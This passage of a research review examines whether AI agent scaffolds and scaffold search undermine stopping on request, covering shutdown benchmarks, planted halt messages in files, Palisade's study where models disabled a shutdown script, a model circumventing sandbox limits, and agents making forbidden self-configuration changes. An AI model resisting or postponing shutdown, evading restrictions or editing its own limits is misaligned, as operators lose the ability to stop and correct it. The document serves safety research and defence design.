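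Suspicion is a different problem, because a model that doubts a message is genuine may be trying to protect its operator. Most of the suspicious replies on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen, and few of them came after a signature check. When Qwen got confirmation there, it failed to comply 1.8% of the time, compared with 28.7% when it didn't. Qwen chose when to ask for confirmation, so the check may not have caused the whole difference.

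Models did not always comply after confirming that an instruction to stop was genuine. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant replies came after a successful check. That share is high because models checked the signature in 74% of all SWE-chat tests, so most replies overall followed a check. Still, some of the non-compliant replies show a clear preference for finishing the task. After confirming a scheduled shutdown, Kimi postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

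The plain stop request had the highest non-compliance rate on SWE-chat, at 2.7%, but in 46% of the labelled failures the agent accepted the instruction and then chose the command for postponing. Those agents appear to have misunderstood the command. The request that cancelled the task had the lowest non-compliance rate on all three datasets. It also included a statement that nobody would use the agent's changes, which removes the usual reason to finish.

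### Stop requests without a signature

Biyani and colleagues had sent the same six requests as plain text before they added the signature check, at one position per task. Reported non-compliance was higher for most models than with the check, and reached 47.5% for Qwen on Terminal-Bench. In 77% of the 502 non-compliant replies on the two benchmarks, the model neither stopped nor registered a refusal or delay.

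In the runs without the check, every reply that lacks a valid stop counts as non-compliant, but in the main runs, empty and malformed replies have a separate category. The first two columns below use the stricter rule for both sets of Terminal-Bench runs. The last column covers stop requests hidden in files, where stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | No valid stop, with check | No valid stop, without check | Planted requests obeyed |
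|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Across all seven models, the share of replies without a valid stop was 9.7% with the check and 17.3% without it. On SWE-bench, it was 3.2% with the check and 6.6% without. The check and its accompanying instructions roughly halved the failures, a much smaller effect than one would expect from the reported non-compliance rates. DeepSeek did far worse with the check on Terminal-Bench, mainly because many of its replies contained neither a valid stop nor further work.

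Without the check, the models disobeyed the token-budget warning most often, in 20.6% of SWE-bench tests and 31.1% of Terminal-Bench tests. Fable 5 failed to stop after this warning in 70% of Terminal-Bench cases but only 2% of SWE-bench cases. The warning ordered the models to terminate immediately, but it also implied that 5% of the budget was left. Kimi replied to one such warning, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

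An ordinary budget reminder is meant to produce that response. One of the searches described earlier added a warning near the limit that prompts the model for its best available patch. If a scaffold sends such warnings, an order to stop because of the budget must be worded so that the model can't mistake it for advice to hurry.

Biyani and colleagues planted copies of the overseer's emergency halt in data that the agent reads during a task, such as a spreadsheet, a code file or a database result. Gemini obeyed 26 of the 32 copies and Qwen obeyed none. Biyani and colleagues conclude that, without a way to check the source of a halt, agents trade the failure of obeying planted halts for that of ignoring real ones.

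The trade-off looks weaker when we compare the same wording in both places. Each model received 50 genuine requests to stop from its overseer and 32 planted copies. Fable 5 failed to stop in 4% of the Terminal-Bench tests with genuine requests, and Kimi in none. Fable 5 obeyed one of the planted copies, and Kimi obeyed five. Some models can apparently use a message's location to judge its authority, although the samples are too small for precise comparisons.

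### A halt during a live run

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, interrupted agents while they were actually running commands, though the models were older. The agents had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes and then write a summary. After the first or second command, a halt notice appeared either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

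GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 interrupted runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was usually the rest of the check. When the instruction to stop arrived in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs and finished anyway. When it arrived in the command output, they never mentioned it. In the same setup, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time.

Munirathinam counts obeying a halt notice in command output as compliance because the server's owner sent it. Biyani and colleagues planted halt instructions in files, which also reached the agent through command output, but they counted obeying them as an error. The model sees much the same text in both cases. An agent that obeys any such text is easy for its operator to stop, but anyone who can edit a file it reads can stop it too.

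Munirathinam then added code to the scaffold that watched for the halt marker and ended the loop. The code stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when the model decided whether to stop. It was almost certain to work in this test, because it ends the run whenever the marker appears. But it means that stopping no longer depends on the model's willingness, provided that the code stays in the scaffold and an attacker can't produce the marker.

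### Failing to adapt after an interruption

An agent can also respond badly to an interruption without resisting it. In one InterruptBench task, the agent compares walking and driving times to a university, and the user supplies the starting point partway through. Zou and colleagues describe a failed run in which the agent left the old starting point in the web form and reported times for the wrong route. A low score on InterruptBench is therefore not evidence that an agent would refuse to stop.

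The six models that Zou and colleagues tested made most of their adjustments within about ten actions of the user's message. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 had finished about 50% of the tasks after ten actions, close to its final 55%. The three open-weight models levelled off between about 23% and 30%. In runs that would have failed with or without the message, most models used more actions and tokens after receiving it, so long runs were again often failed runs.

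Repeated messages did not usually confuse the stronger models. In a separate test with up to three interruptions, Opus 4.5 solved 21% of tasks after one message and 42% after three. Some rise was likely because each message supplied information the agent needed, but DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 21.2% after two messages to 20.6% after three, a difference of only one task.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* examines the same issue while a model is working on a single answer. The main experiments in its current version use Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2 on mathematics and programming problems. The researchers interrupted each model's reasoning at a chosen point, then either ended the reasoning, told the model to hurry or changed the problem.

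When researchers ended the reasoning early, the final answer was sometimes ten times as long as usual, because the model continued to reason inside the answer. On programming problems, it did this in code comments. The interruption closed only the section meant for reasoning, and the model still had to write an answer, so this may not be a case of carrying on after being told to stop, although it resembles one.

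When told to hurry, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once on harder problems and gave wrong answers, which lowered accuracy by up to 30%. The researchers call this panic. An agent that reacted the same way to a budget warning would stop promptly but hand in poor work, so a test of interruptions also has to check the quality of the work the agent leaves behind.

Late changes to the problem lowered accuracy by up to 60%. About 80% of the resulting errors involved what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model questioned the update and continued with the old problem. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice confirming that the user had sent the update removed the effect on the two easier mathematics sets. Doubt about a message's source therefore causes problems here as well as in ShutdownMod, although nobody asked these models to shut down.

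### Shutdown before the task is finished

Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, gave models a more direct way to resist. Biyani and colleagues cite its study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), as showing that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. In Palisade's original setup, the model solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. Some models then disabled the shutdown script and kept working.

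Critics objected that the model was told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no clear rule about which took priority. In a similar test, they explicitly put shutdown above everything else, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every run. The models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems. In Palisade's follow-up, clearer instructions reduced the resistance without removing it, so the exact wording evidently matters.

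The two sides agree more than this suggests. Both largely attribute the behaviour to a push to complete the task, and the critics mainly objected to treating it as evidence of a wish to survive. That push matters for a scaffold search because a search that added a prompt rule against leaving work unfinished would recreate the conflict the critics had removed.

ShutdownMod is similarly ambiguous. Its instructions list termination, postponement and refusal as commands the model may use, and do not specify that a confirmed request to stop overrides the task. The requests are clear orders to stop, but some models may have postponed because the test offered that option. Repeating the test with an explicit order of priority between the request and the task would show how many postponements had this cause.

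OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes persistence outside a constructed test. OpenAI had trained a model to work autonomously for very long periods and gave staff limited access to it. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new model often kept trying and in some cases got around its restrictions.

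OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and trained the new model to retain them better. A separate monitor now reviews the whole session and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

The account comes from the company itself and gives no rates, so readers can't tell from it how common the behaviour was. It also concerns obstacles the model met during its work, and describes no case in which the model carried on after someone told it to stop. An agent that works around a technical barrier may still stop when a person asks, though a habit of treating barriers as problems to solve is not reassuring.

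### Separating the model from the scaffold

These results mostly compare models, with the scaffold held fixed. In one part of ShutdownMod, Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models the same plain stop request on 50 SWE-bench tasks. Seven models always complied, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44% of tests and Qwen 3.5 9B in 78%. Those differences must come largely from the models and their training, not from a scaffold search.

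Training also seems to explain some of the extra work agents do when nobody interrupts them. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studied a coding agent that kept testing a fix that already worked. When the researchers replaced an instruction to test unusual cases with one to submit as soon as the relevant tests passed, the cost fell by only 8.4%. Ending the run with a rule outside the model saved a further 36%.

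The researchers also asked the agent, after its first successful test, whether it would submit now. It said yes in 6–7% of 439 cases and mostly ignored the question. In 61–72% of the cases where it continued, its patch would already have passed the hidden tests. The prompt was therefore not the main cause of this persistence.

The scaffold also affects stopping. With the model unchanged, ShutdownMod's signature check changed how often the model produced a valid stop, and Munirathinam's interceptor ended runs that the model would have continued. But people wrote both changes specifically for stopping, so neither shows what happens when a search changes a scaffold to raise its score.

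The first retry loop in the Darwin Gödel Machine could keep an agent running after its model complies with a request to stop. Suppose the model receives a stop message before it has edited anything and ends its work. Because the patch is empty, the loop counts the attempt as a failure and starts a new session. That session begins with instructions to change the source files and, unless other code carries the stop message over, no sign that the user wanted the agent to stop. ShutdownMod would record the model's reply as compliance, even though the user would see the agent continue.

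This is an inference from the published code. Researchers could test it by running the initial agent and the best agent from the same search with the same model, tasks and sandbox. They would interrupt each agent during its runs, sometimes with a message to the model and sometimes with a cancel signal to the program. Both agents would first need the same way of receiving messages.

How an agent responds also depends on when it is stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends testing stops while the model is replying, while a tool is running, while an approval request is open and during the wait before a retry. One fault it records is that the software treats a stop during a retry wait as a failure. A test that interrupted agents only between ordinary steps would miss this fault, and so would any replay of recorded histories.

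For each run, the researchers would record whether the model chose to stop, whether the scaffold started anything new and how long all its processes took to end. They would also include some unauthorised stop messages, because a scaffold that halts for any text would otherwise look better than it is. A third agent, with a hand-written loop allowing the same number of attempts, would help separate the effect of search from that of retrying. The experiment would need more than one search, as would the proposed test of where retry loops come from.

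The runs would need careful matching, because a searched scaffold may finish before the interruption arrives, or reach the same step with much less of the work done. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) faced a similar problem when it compared agents that had different tools for ending a run but met the same lasting obstacles. It dropped 73 of 4,344 pairs because the agent had not found enough evidence of the obstacle in at least one of the two runs. Researchers comparing scaffolds could interrupt at a shared event, such as the first failed test, and report how many runs never reached it.

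If the model chose to stop equally often in both scaffolds but the searched scaffold kept starting new attempts, the control code would be at fault, and training the model to be more obedient would not fix the problem. If the model chose to stop less often in the searched scaffold, the more likely causes would be the evolved prompt or the way the scaffold presents the stop request. Repeating the comparison with a more compliant model would show whether its compliance makes up for the scaffold's changes.

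## Whether persistent scaffolds are a failure of corrigibility

A scaffold that starts a new attempt after its model has agreed to stop is hard to interrupt. Whether it is also incorrigible is less clear, because the theory of corrigibility mostly concerns agents that have a reason to prevent their own shutdown, and a retry loop has no reasons. The argument that scaffold search leads to incorrigible agents has five premises:

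1. The score rewards persistence.
2. Stopping on request earns nothing or costs points.
3. The search can change the code or prompts that govern stopping.
4. These changes affect real interruptions as well as benchmark runs.
5. The resulting agent resists correction.

### How far each premise holds

Premise 1 follows from the arithmetic of retrying when the score counts only solved tasks, extra attempts carry no penalty, and the checker is more likely to accept correct work than wrong work. It can fail under other scores, as it does on ARC-AGI-3. The runs in StarHarness got shorter even under a score based on completed work.

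Most users want a coding agent to try again by default but stop when asked. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes general preferences from preferences after a command. Thorstad's dog generally prefers to eat what he has picked up on a walk, but prefers to drop it once told to. A success rate rewards persistence but doesn't measure whether an agent stops when asked.

Premise 2 holds in its weaker form because ordinary benchmarks contain no stop requests, so stopping earns nothing. Stopping loses points only if a search includes interrupted runs and counts them as failures, and none of the searches described above is reported to do so. But the weaker form is enough for a shorter argument without premise 1, because an unrelated edit can break untested cancellation code.

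Premise 3 depends on which parts of the agent can be changed. The DGM's agents edit their own code, including the loop that controls whether they try again, while at least one other search kept its step and time limits fixed.

Even if a search can edit everything inside the scaffold, an operator can still kill the run from outside. This addresses most of the worry that nobody could stop such an agent in an emergency, because no exception handler can catch the deletion of the container it runs in. It works only if somebody has that access, the kill reaches any jobs the agent has started on other machines, and nothing restarts the run. Killing the run doesn't help a user who wants to redirect the agent, for example by telling it to leave one file alone or switch to a different bug, because those requests still go through the scaffold.

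For code, premise 4 requires few further assumptions, because the same loop runs on the benchmark and on a user's machine. If the loop catches cancellations, it will catch any that pass through it in either place. However, no published account describes a scaffold found by search that has this fault. For prompts, the premise is conjecture, because it requires a rule against leaving work unfinished to change how the model treats a genuine request to stop.

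Thorstad rejects an assumption behind a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar that might otherwise support the conjecture. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and they construct new situations in which most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that current models carry what they have learned over to similar cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, a model that usually obeys stop requests will probably obey them under a new prompt, though it may not always. Biyani and colleagues found that the same models complied in one setting but not in another.

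The model can also override the scaffold. A compliant model may stop even if its prompt urges it to finish, but it can't help if the scaffold never delivers the stop request or a retry loop starts a new session. A model that resists stopping may carry on in a scaffold that reliably delivers stop requests, though code that ends the loop on a cancel signal will still stop it unless it has left background processes running.

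Premise 5 is the weakest. It is false for a finished scaffold that its operators can inspect, and true only under some conditions for a search that keeps running. A scaffold is ordinary code, which a programmer can read and repair far more easily than a model's weights, and a faulty retry loop doesn't stop anyone from repairing it. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and in the audit of harness tampering, unwanted early edits survived to the end of long searches. The repair may also be temporary. If the fault raised the score, a search that resumes from the repaired scaffold will tend to bring it back until somebody changes the score or moves the stopping code to where the search can't edit it.

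### Faults, selection and goals

One reason an agent can fail to stop is that its scaffold never processes the stop signal. The bare `except:` described earlier causes this by accident when it catches a cancellation. This is an ordinary software fault, and it need not raise the score.

A search may also select scaffolds because they keep running after a stop request. If interrupted runs earn credit only for tasks solved before the interruption, designs that ignore stop requests score higher and have more descendants. In this case, called selected continuation, no part of the scaffold has to represent the request or predict what would be lost by stopping.

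An agent can avoid shutdown for the sake of a goal only if it can predict the effects of being shut down. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, explains that a robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot that values only chess will give a very low rating to any action that lets people turn it off. The robot doesn't need a fear of death or a survival instinct, and the same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

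Omohundro says that evolution puts pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas a system that examines itself can look for weaknesses nobody has exploited yet. This difference helps to separate selected continuation from goal-driven avoidance. A scaffold search is limited in the same way as evolution, so it can favour ignoring stop requests as such only if they occur in scored runs. An agent that reasons about shutdown could take precautions against a stop request even if it has never received one.

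An experiment could also distinguish an agent that resists shutdown in order to finish its task from one that persists only because of a retry loop. The operator would tell the agent that another agent will finish the task after the shutdown. This would give the first kind of agent less reason to resist, but the retry loop would run exactly as before.

Thorstad doubts that Omohundro's argument proves as much as it seems to. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a stop request can then outweigh the value of carrying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to Turner and colleagues' formal version of the argument, which is that a result that holds for most ways of rearranging an agent's values is weak evidence of how that particular agent will behave.

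Palisade's experiment, in which some models disabled a shutdown script to keep working, is the closest evidence so far of goal-driven avoidance. Thorstad stresses how much the instructions mattered. At first, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. A request to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4, which fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Resistance that mostly disappears with a clear instruction looks more like a misjudgement about what the task required than a settled policy of staying on. Still, the models that disabled the script acted against shutdown, which a retry loop cannot plan to do.

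Do missed signals and selected continuation deserve the name "incorrigible"? Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions for a corrigible system:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

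They add that it is easy to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. In their view, corrigibility problems begin when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code or manipulating the people who would press the button. A retry loop can't consider either, so by that standard it is not a corrigibility problem if the loop misses a stop signal or keeps running because the search selected for persistence.

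The condition about self-modification, however, supports the view that persistent scaffolds are a failure of corrigibility. A DGM parent writes its child's code, so if the child no longer responds to a cancel command, the parent has not preserved the operators' ability to stop the system, whatever the reason for the change.

On balance, it is misleading to call a missed signal a failure of corrigibility, because operators can still change the scaffold even though one way of stopping it has failed. Selected continuation is closer to such a failure. Here too the scaffold does not oppose a repair, but the search and the scaffold together may undo it. Goal-driven avoidance fits the term fully, but nobody has shown that a scaffold search produces it.

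The choice of word matters because the remedies differ. A programmer can fix a missed signal in one line of code, but if the search selected agents for continuing to run, the score has to change. For an agent that has a reason to resist, Soares and colleagues think restraints are the wrong approach. They compare them to fixing a toaster that burns bread by building a cooling device into it, and would prefer a design that never had the incentive to resist. That standard is demanding for a future system that could outwit its designers, but a loop that a container timeout will reliably end doesn't need to meet it.

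### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, ask how to keep an agent from learning to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again.

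Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two methods of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Both keep an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from each action in each state. After each step, they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (Q of the best action in the next state)

Sarsa: r + γ × (Q of the action actually taken in the next state)

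Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. If a person overrides the agent in the next state, Q-learning still uses the best action the agent could have chosen there, while Sarsa uses the action the person forced on the agent.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with an agent that can stay home or go out. Staying home earns 0.9 per step, and going out earns 1 per step, including the move itself. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying home is worth 1.8 in total and going out is worth 2. Suppose operators interrupt at least half of the steps away from home, each time sending the agent back with no reward. Going out is then worth less than 1.75 in practice. Sarsa learns this and keeps the agent at home, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still values going out at 2. A small change fixes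 Sarsa. When a person overrides the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

In the warehouse, the agent avoids interruptions just by staying indoors, but it is more worrying when an agent disables them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a small grid where one tile interrupts the agent half the time and a button turns that interruption off. An agent that simply maximises its reward presses the button.

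Unlike Q-learning and Sarsa, a scaffold search keeps no estimates for single actions. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search over whole policies can easily be made safe. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyse such methods, including genetic algorithms, which use only an agent's total reward. They conclude that these methods allow two kinds of evasion. The agent can steer towards situations where interruptions constrain it less, for example by disabling an off switch, or it can avoid behaviour that triggers an interruption.

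A search that compares whole scaffolds by their scores has the same form as what Langlois and Everitt studied, though they did not study scaffolds. This complicates the case for the outer kill switch. If operators kill runs during the search and those runs count as failures, a design that hands its work to a process the kill doesn't reach will score higher. Using the kill switch only after the search has finished creates no pressure towards such designs.

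### Leaving interrupted runs out of the score

Dropping interrupted runs from the score removed the advantage of ignoring users in the earlier comparison of scoring rules, but there the user interrupted both designs equally often. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own, and *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example. Before a discount that applies to both, one action is worth 1/2 and another 1/3. The worse action sometimes leads to a state where operators always interrupt. Deleting those episodes leaves only its good outcomes and raises its estimated value to 2/3. The agent then prefers the worse action, which also makes interruptions more likely.

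The same thing could happen in a scaffold search, because users are more likely to interrupt an agent that is visibly going wrong. Suppose a careful scaffold solves 50 of 100 tasks and nobody interrupts it. A reckless one solves 40 and fails 30, and in the other 30 runs the user steps in after seeing it edit the wrong files. If the interrupted runs are excluded, the reckless scaffold scores 40 out of 70, or 57%, and beats the careful one's 50%. Excluding interrupted runs is neutral only when the interruptions are unrelated to how the scaffold behaves.

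Rewarding designs for stopping has a similar weakness if they can influence how often people interrupt them. Soares and colleagues prove this for an agent with one source of utility when its shutdown button is pressed and another when it isn't. The agent will give up some utility to prevent the press if shutting down is worth too little, or to cause it if shutting down is worth too much. In a search, a design that solves half of its uninterrupted runs and earns a full point for each stop scores 55% when users interrupt 10% of its runs. If it alarms them into interrupting 30%, it scores 65%. Half a point for stopping would remove the incentive to cause or prevent interruptions, but only until the designs improve.

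Rerunning each interrupted task without the interruption, and scoring that result instead, would match Q-learning more closely. Designs would then gain nothing by avoiding or provoking interruptions, but the score would still not test whether they stop when told to. Orseau and Armstrong can ignore this because they impose the interruption on whatever policy the agent has learned, so learning cannot change the interruption mechanism. A scaffold search offers the same guarantee only if it cannot edit the stopping code.

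### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility aims to make an agent indifferent to being stopped, whereas Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for a positive reason for it to accept being switched off. Their robot's objective is to do what is best for a person, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

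Suppose the action has a 0.7 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.3 chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the person knows which case it is and vetoes the bad one, deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot gains 6 by deferring because the person's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

In general, the gain with a perfectly rational person is the smaller of the expected benefit from the good outcomes (here 7) and the expected harm from the bad ones (here 6). If completing the action is always good, the expected harm is zero, so the gain is too.

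The value of waiting also depends on how often the person errs. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e in both cases. Waiting is then worth 7 − 13e, which beats acting at once as long as the person is wrong less than about 46% of the time. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is worth +10, waiting beats acting only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that too much uncertainty is also a problem, since a robot that asks about everything is of little use.

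A success-rate score counts every completion as good. Suppose a search scores designs on the action above but counts each completion as +10, because the tests pass whether or not the user wanted the change. The design that acts at once scores 10, and the design that asks scores 7, since the user vetoes 30% of the actions. The average value to the user is 1 for the design that acts at once and 7 for the design that asks. The search would therefore choose the design that is worse for the user, even though no part of the scaffold represents the user's wishes or acts against them.

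Adding stop requests at random moments would not correct this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if whether the robot is stopped has nothing to do with the value of its action, as when lightning strikes it, waiting for the person is never better than the better of its other two options, acting at once or switching itself off. A benchmark would reward deferring only if the user had a reason to stop the agent, such as a mistaken bug report, and the agent lost points for finishing anyway. Scaffolds that check with the user could then outscore those that don't.

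### Thornley's proposal and equal run lengths

Elliott Thornley, one of the ShutdownMod researchers, takes a different approach. Thorstad describes Thornley's theorem that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, the agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. Thornley proposes removing that preference by giving the agent preferences only between trajectories of the same length. It would rather collect two coins than one in a five-step run, but it has no preference between a five-step run and a two-step run. Such an agent has no reason to make its run longer, which removes one motive for resisting shutdown.

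Cullen and colleagues, whose experiment Thorstad describes, trained agents in small grid worlds where they collected coins and could press buttons that postponed the end of the game. A special reward encouraged the agents to vary the length of their runs. The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly an agent chose among the available lengths, and usefulness by how many coins it collected compared with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

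Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a loss. Suppose a short game allows one coin and a long one allows ten. A neutral agent that always collects every available coin averages 5.5, while an ordinary agent that always postpones the end collects ten, yet both get a perfect score for usefulness. Longer runs are often better for good reasons, and a neutral agent gives up that benefit.

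Researchers could borrow the idea for scaffold search by comparing designs at equal run lengths. In the earlier example, raising the step limit from 40 to 200 increased the number of solved tasks from 18 to 21. If the researchers had tested each design's work after 40 steps, both versions would have solved 18, and the search would not have favoured the higher limit. To avoid favouring only quick designs, they could choose the run length at random on each turn of the search, so a design that needs 200 steps would still win some comparisons.

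The method would remove the reward for longer runs and little else. A scaffold could still fit more work into each step, for instance by starting several attempts in parallel, unless the researchers also fixed the number of tokens or the computing time. Retries that fit within 40 steps would still raise the score, as they should. The method also would not test the cancellation code.

Equal-length comparison also differs from Thornley's proposal, which is to change what an agent prefers. Cullen and colleagues trained their agents in line with that proposal. A search with equal run lengths changes only which scaffolds survive, and the language model inside them keeps the preferences it learned in training. If that model tends to put finishing the task above a request to stop, the tendency will be present in every scaffold the search produces.

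## Search procedures that preserve stopping

A designer can help ensure that agents still stop when interrupted by restricting what the search may edit before it begins, using tests and scoring during the search, and examining the winning design afterwards. Several recent projects have built such measures into scaffold searches, but mostly to keep agents from failing tasks they had already solved or to prevent harmful actions. None of the projects appears to have tested whether these measures preserve an agent's response to an interruption.

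### Stopping code outside the editable surface

The first measure is to put the hard limits and the interruption handling in the runner, which the search cannot edit. To guard against retry loops, the runner must control more than the time limit. For example, every call to the language model could pass through a small program outside the scaffold. When the user stops a run, this program blocks all further calls from it, and the runner then deletes the container. A retry loop might still catch the cancellation and open a new session, but that session could not reach the model.

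*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search with a clear boundary of this kind. The proposer may change only the file that sets the agent's instructions, tools and other options, while the model, evaluator and budget stay fixed. But that file includes an optional limit on tool messages. In one run, the search switched this limit on and set it to 50, with a message telling the agent to stop repeating itself and "choose the smallest remaining implementation step". The edit redirects a stuck agent rather than ending the run. The change is probably useful, but it shows that a declared boundary can still leave a limit open to editing by the search.

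Telling the proposer not to change the limits is a poor substitute for enforcing them. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) studied agents that can change their own configuration. For example, a user might ask to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, and the quickest way to do that is to open the agent to the local network. With no protection, GPT-5.6 Luna saved a forbidden change in 25 of 72 cases.

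A prompt that listed the protected settings by name stopped every request that used those names, but not requests that only described a goal. Requests that only described a goal led to forbidden changes in 10 of 36 cases with the prompt and 8 of 36 without it. A prompt that described the forbidden effects stopped these requests but not those that named the settings. When the configuration tool itself blocked forbidden changes, none got through in 167 cases, although the models attempted one in 65 of them.

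The refusal covered only that one tool, so an agent with a shell could have edited the configuration file directly. The DGM's agents have a shell, so their limits would have to be in files they can't write to, or on another machine. The same goes for the acceptance rule, which becomes "another object of optimization" if an agent can loosen it, according to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026).

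Protecting code also prevents the search from improving it, for example by finding a better way to save unfinished work. The loss may be small. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) ran four searches in which a language model freely rewrote a scaffold's text, and they restored the safety rules after each edit. The final scaffolds solved more ordinary tasks than those from their other free-rewriting searches. In a different setting, though, freezing a single rule lowered task success by 5 percentage points.

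One of the four scaffolds also shows how a search can get around frozen text. It gained a tip, outside the protected rules, against "extra profile/account checks". An editable prompt could similarly tell the model to finish its current plan before reading new messages, so a user who wanted to redirect the agent would have to wait.

### Stop tests in the acceptance rule

The second measure is to reject any change that makes stopping worse. Self-Harness already has a rule of this form for solved tasks. It divides the tasks into a held-in set, whose logs the proposer sees, and a held-out set, whose logs it doesn't see. If Δ_in and Δ_out are the changes in the number of tasks solved, the search accepts an edit only when

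Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_out) > 0

In all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, the final scaffold solved more tasks in both sets, with overall gains of 3.5 to 40.6 points. The held-out gains may be somewhat inflated, because the search used the held-out set to decide which edits to keep. The rule also compares only totals, so an edit can pass if it makes the scaffold solve two new tasks but fail one it used to solve. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write that higher-stakes changes would need stronger gates.

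A designer could require a new scaffold to pass every stop test. This requirement would fit easily into *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), where the development agent records acceptance conditions before validation and can include checks of particular behaviours. Other searches already reject changes on safety grounds. *SafeEvolve* (2026) rejects changes that worsen safety, ordinary task success or the quality of execution. *SHE* (2026) evaluates safety and usefulness together, and after accepting an update in round 5 it accepted no other until round 17.

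The stop tests should include unauthorised requests as well as genuine ones, and confirm that each request arrived while the agent was still working. A system can pass a test that never exercises its safeguard. This happened when Hossain and Mahmud tested their runtime with six hostile web pages. None led to a harmful action, but only because the model never attempted one.

Even good tests can miss a gradual loss of protection if the scaffold has several safeguards that do the same job. To study this, So and colleagues used an agent with four written rules against using another person's login details. In each of eight rounds, they proposed deleting one of these rules, and an acceptance rule determined whether the deletion was kept. They called a scaffold unprotected if the agent misused login details in more than 5% of test runs. The table shows the results of six searches under each acceptance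 rule, including how the final scaffolds performed with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

| A deletion passes if the new scaffold | Searches ending unprotected | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| Also passes a 120-run misuse test | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| Also stays safe with any one rule removed | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| Solves significantly more tasks | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

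As long as one rule still prevents the misuse, deleting another barely changes test results. Under the 120-run test, the scaffolds stayed safe with the original model but lost most of their redundant protection, including rules that the weaker model needed. A scaffold with two ways to stop, such as a signal handler and a check between attempts, needs a similar test in which the designer disables each in turn and sees whether the other still works.

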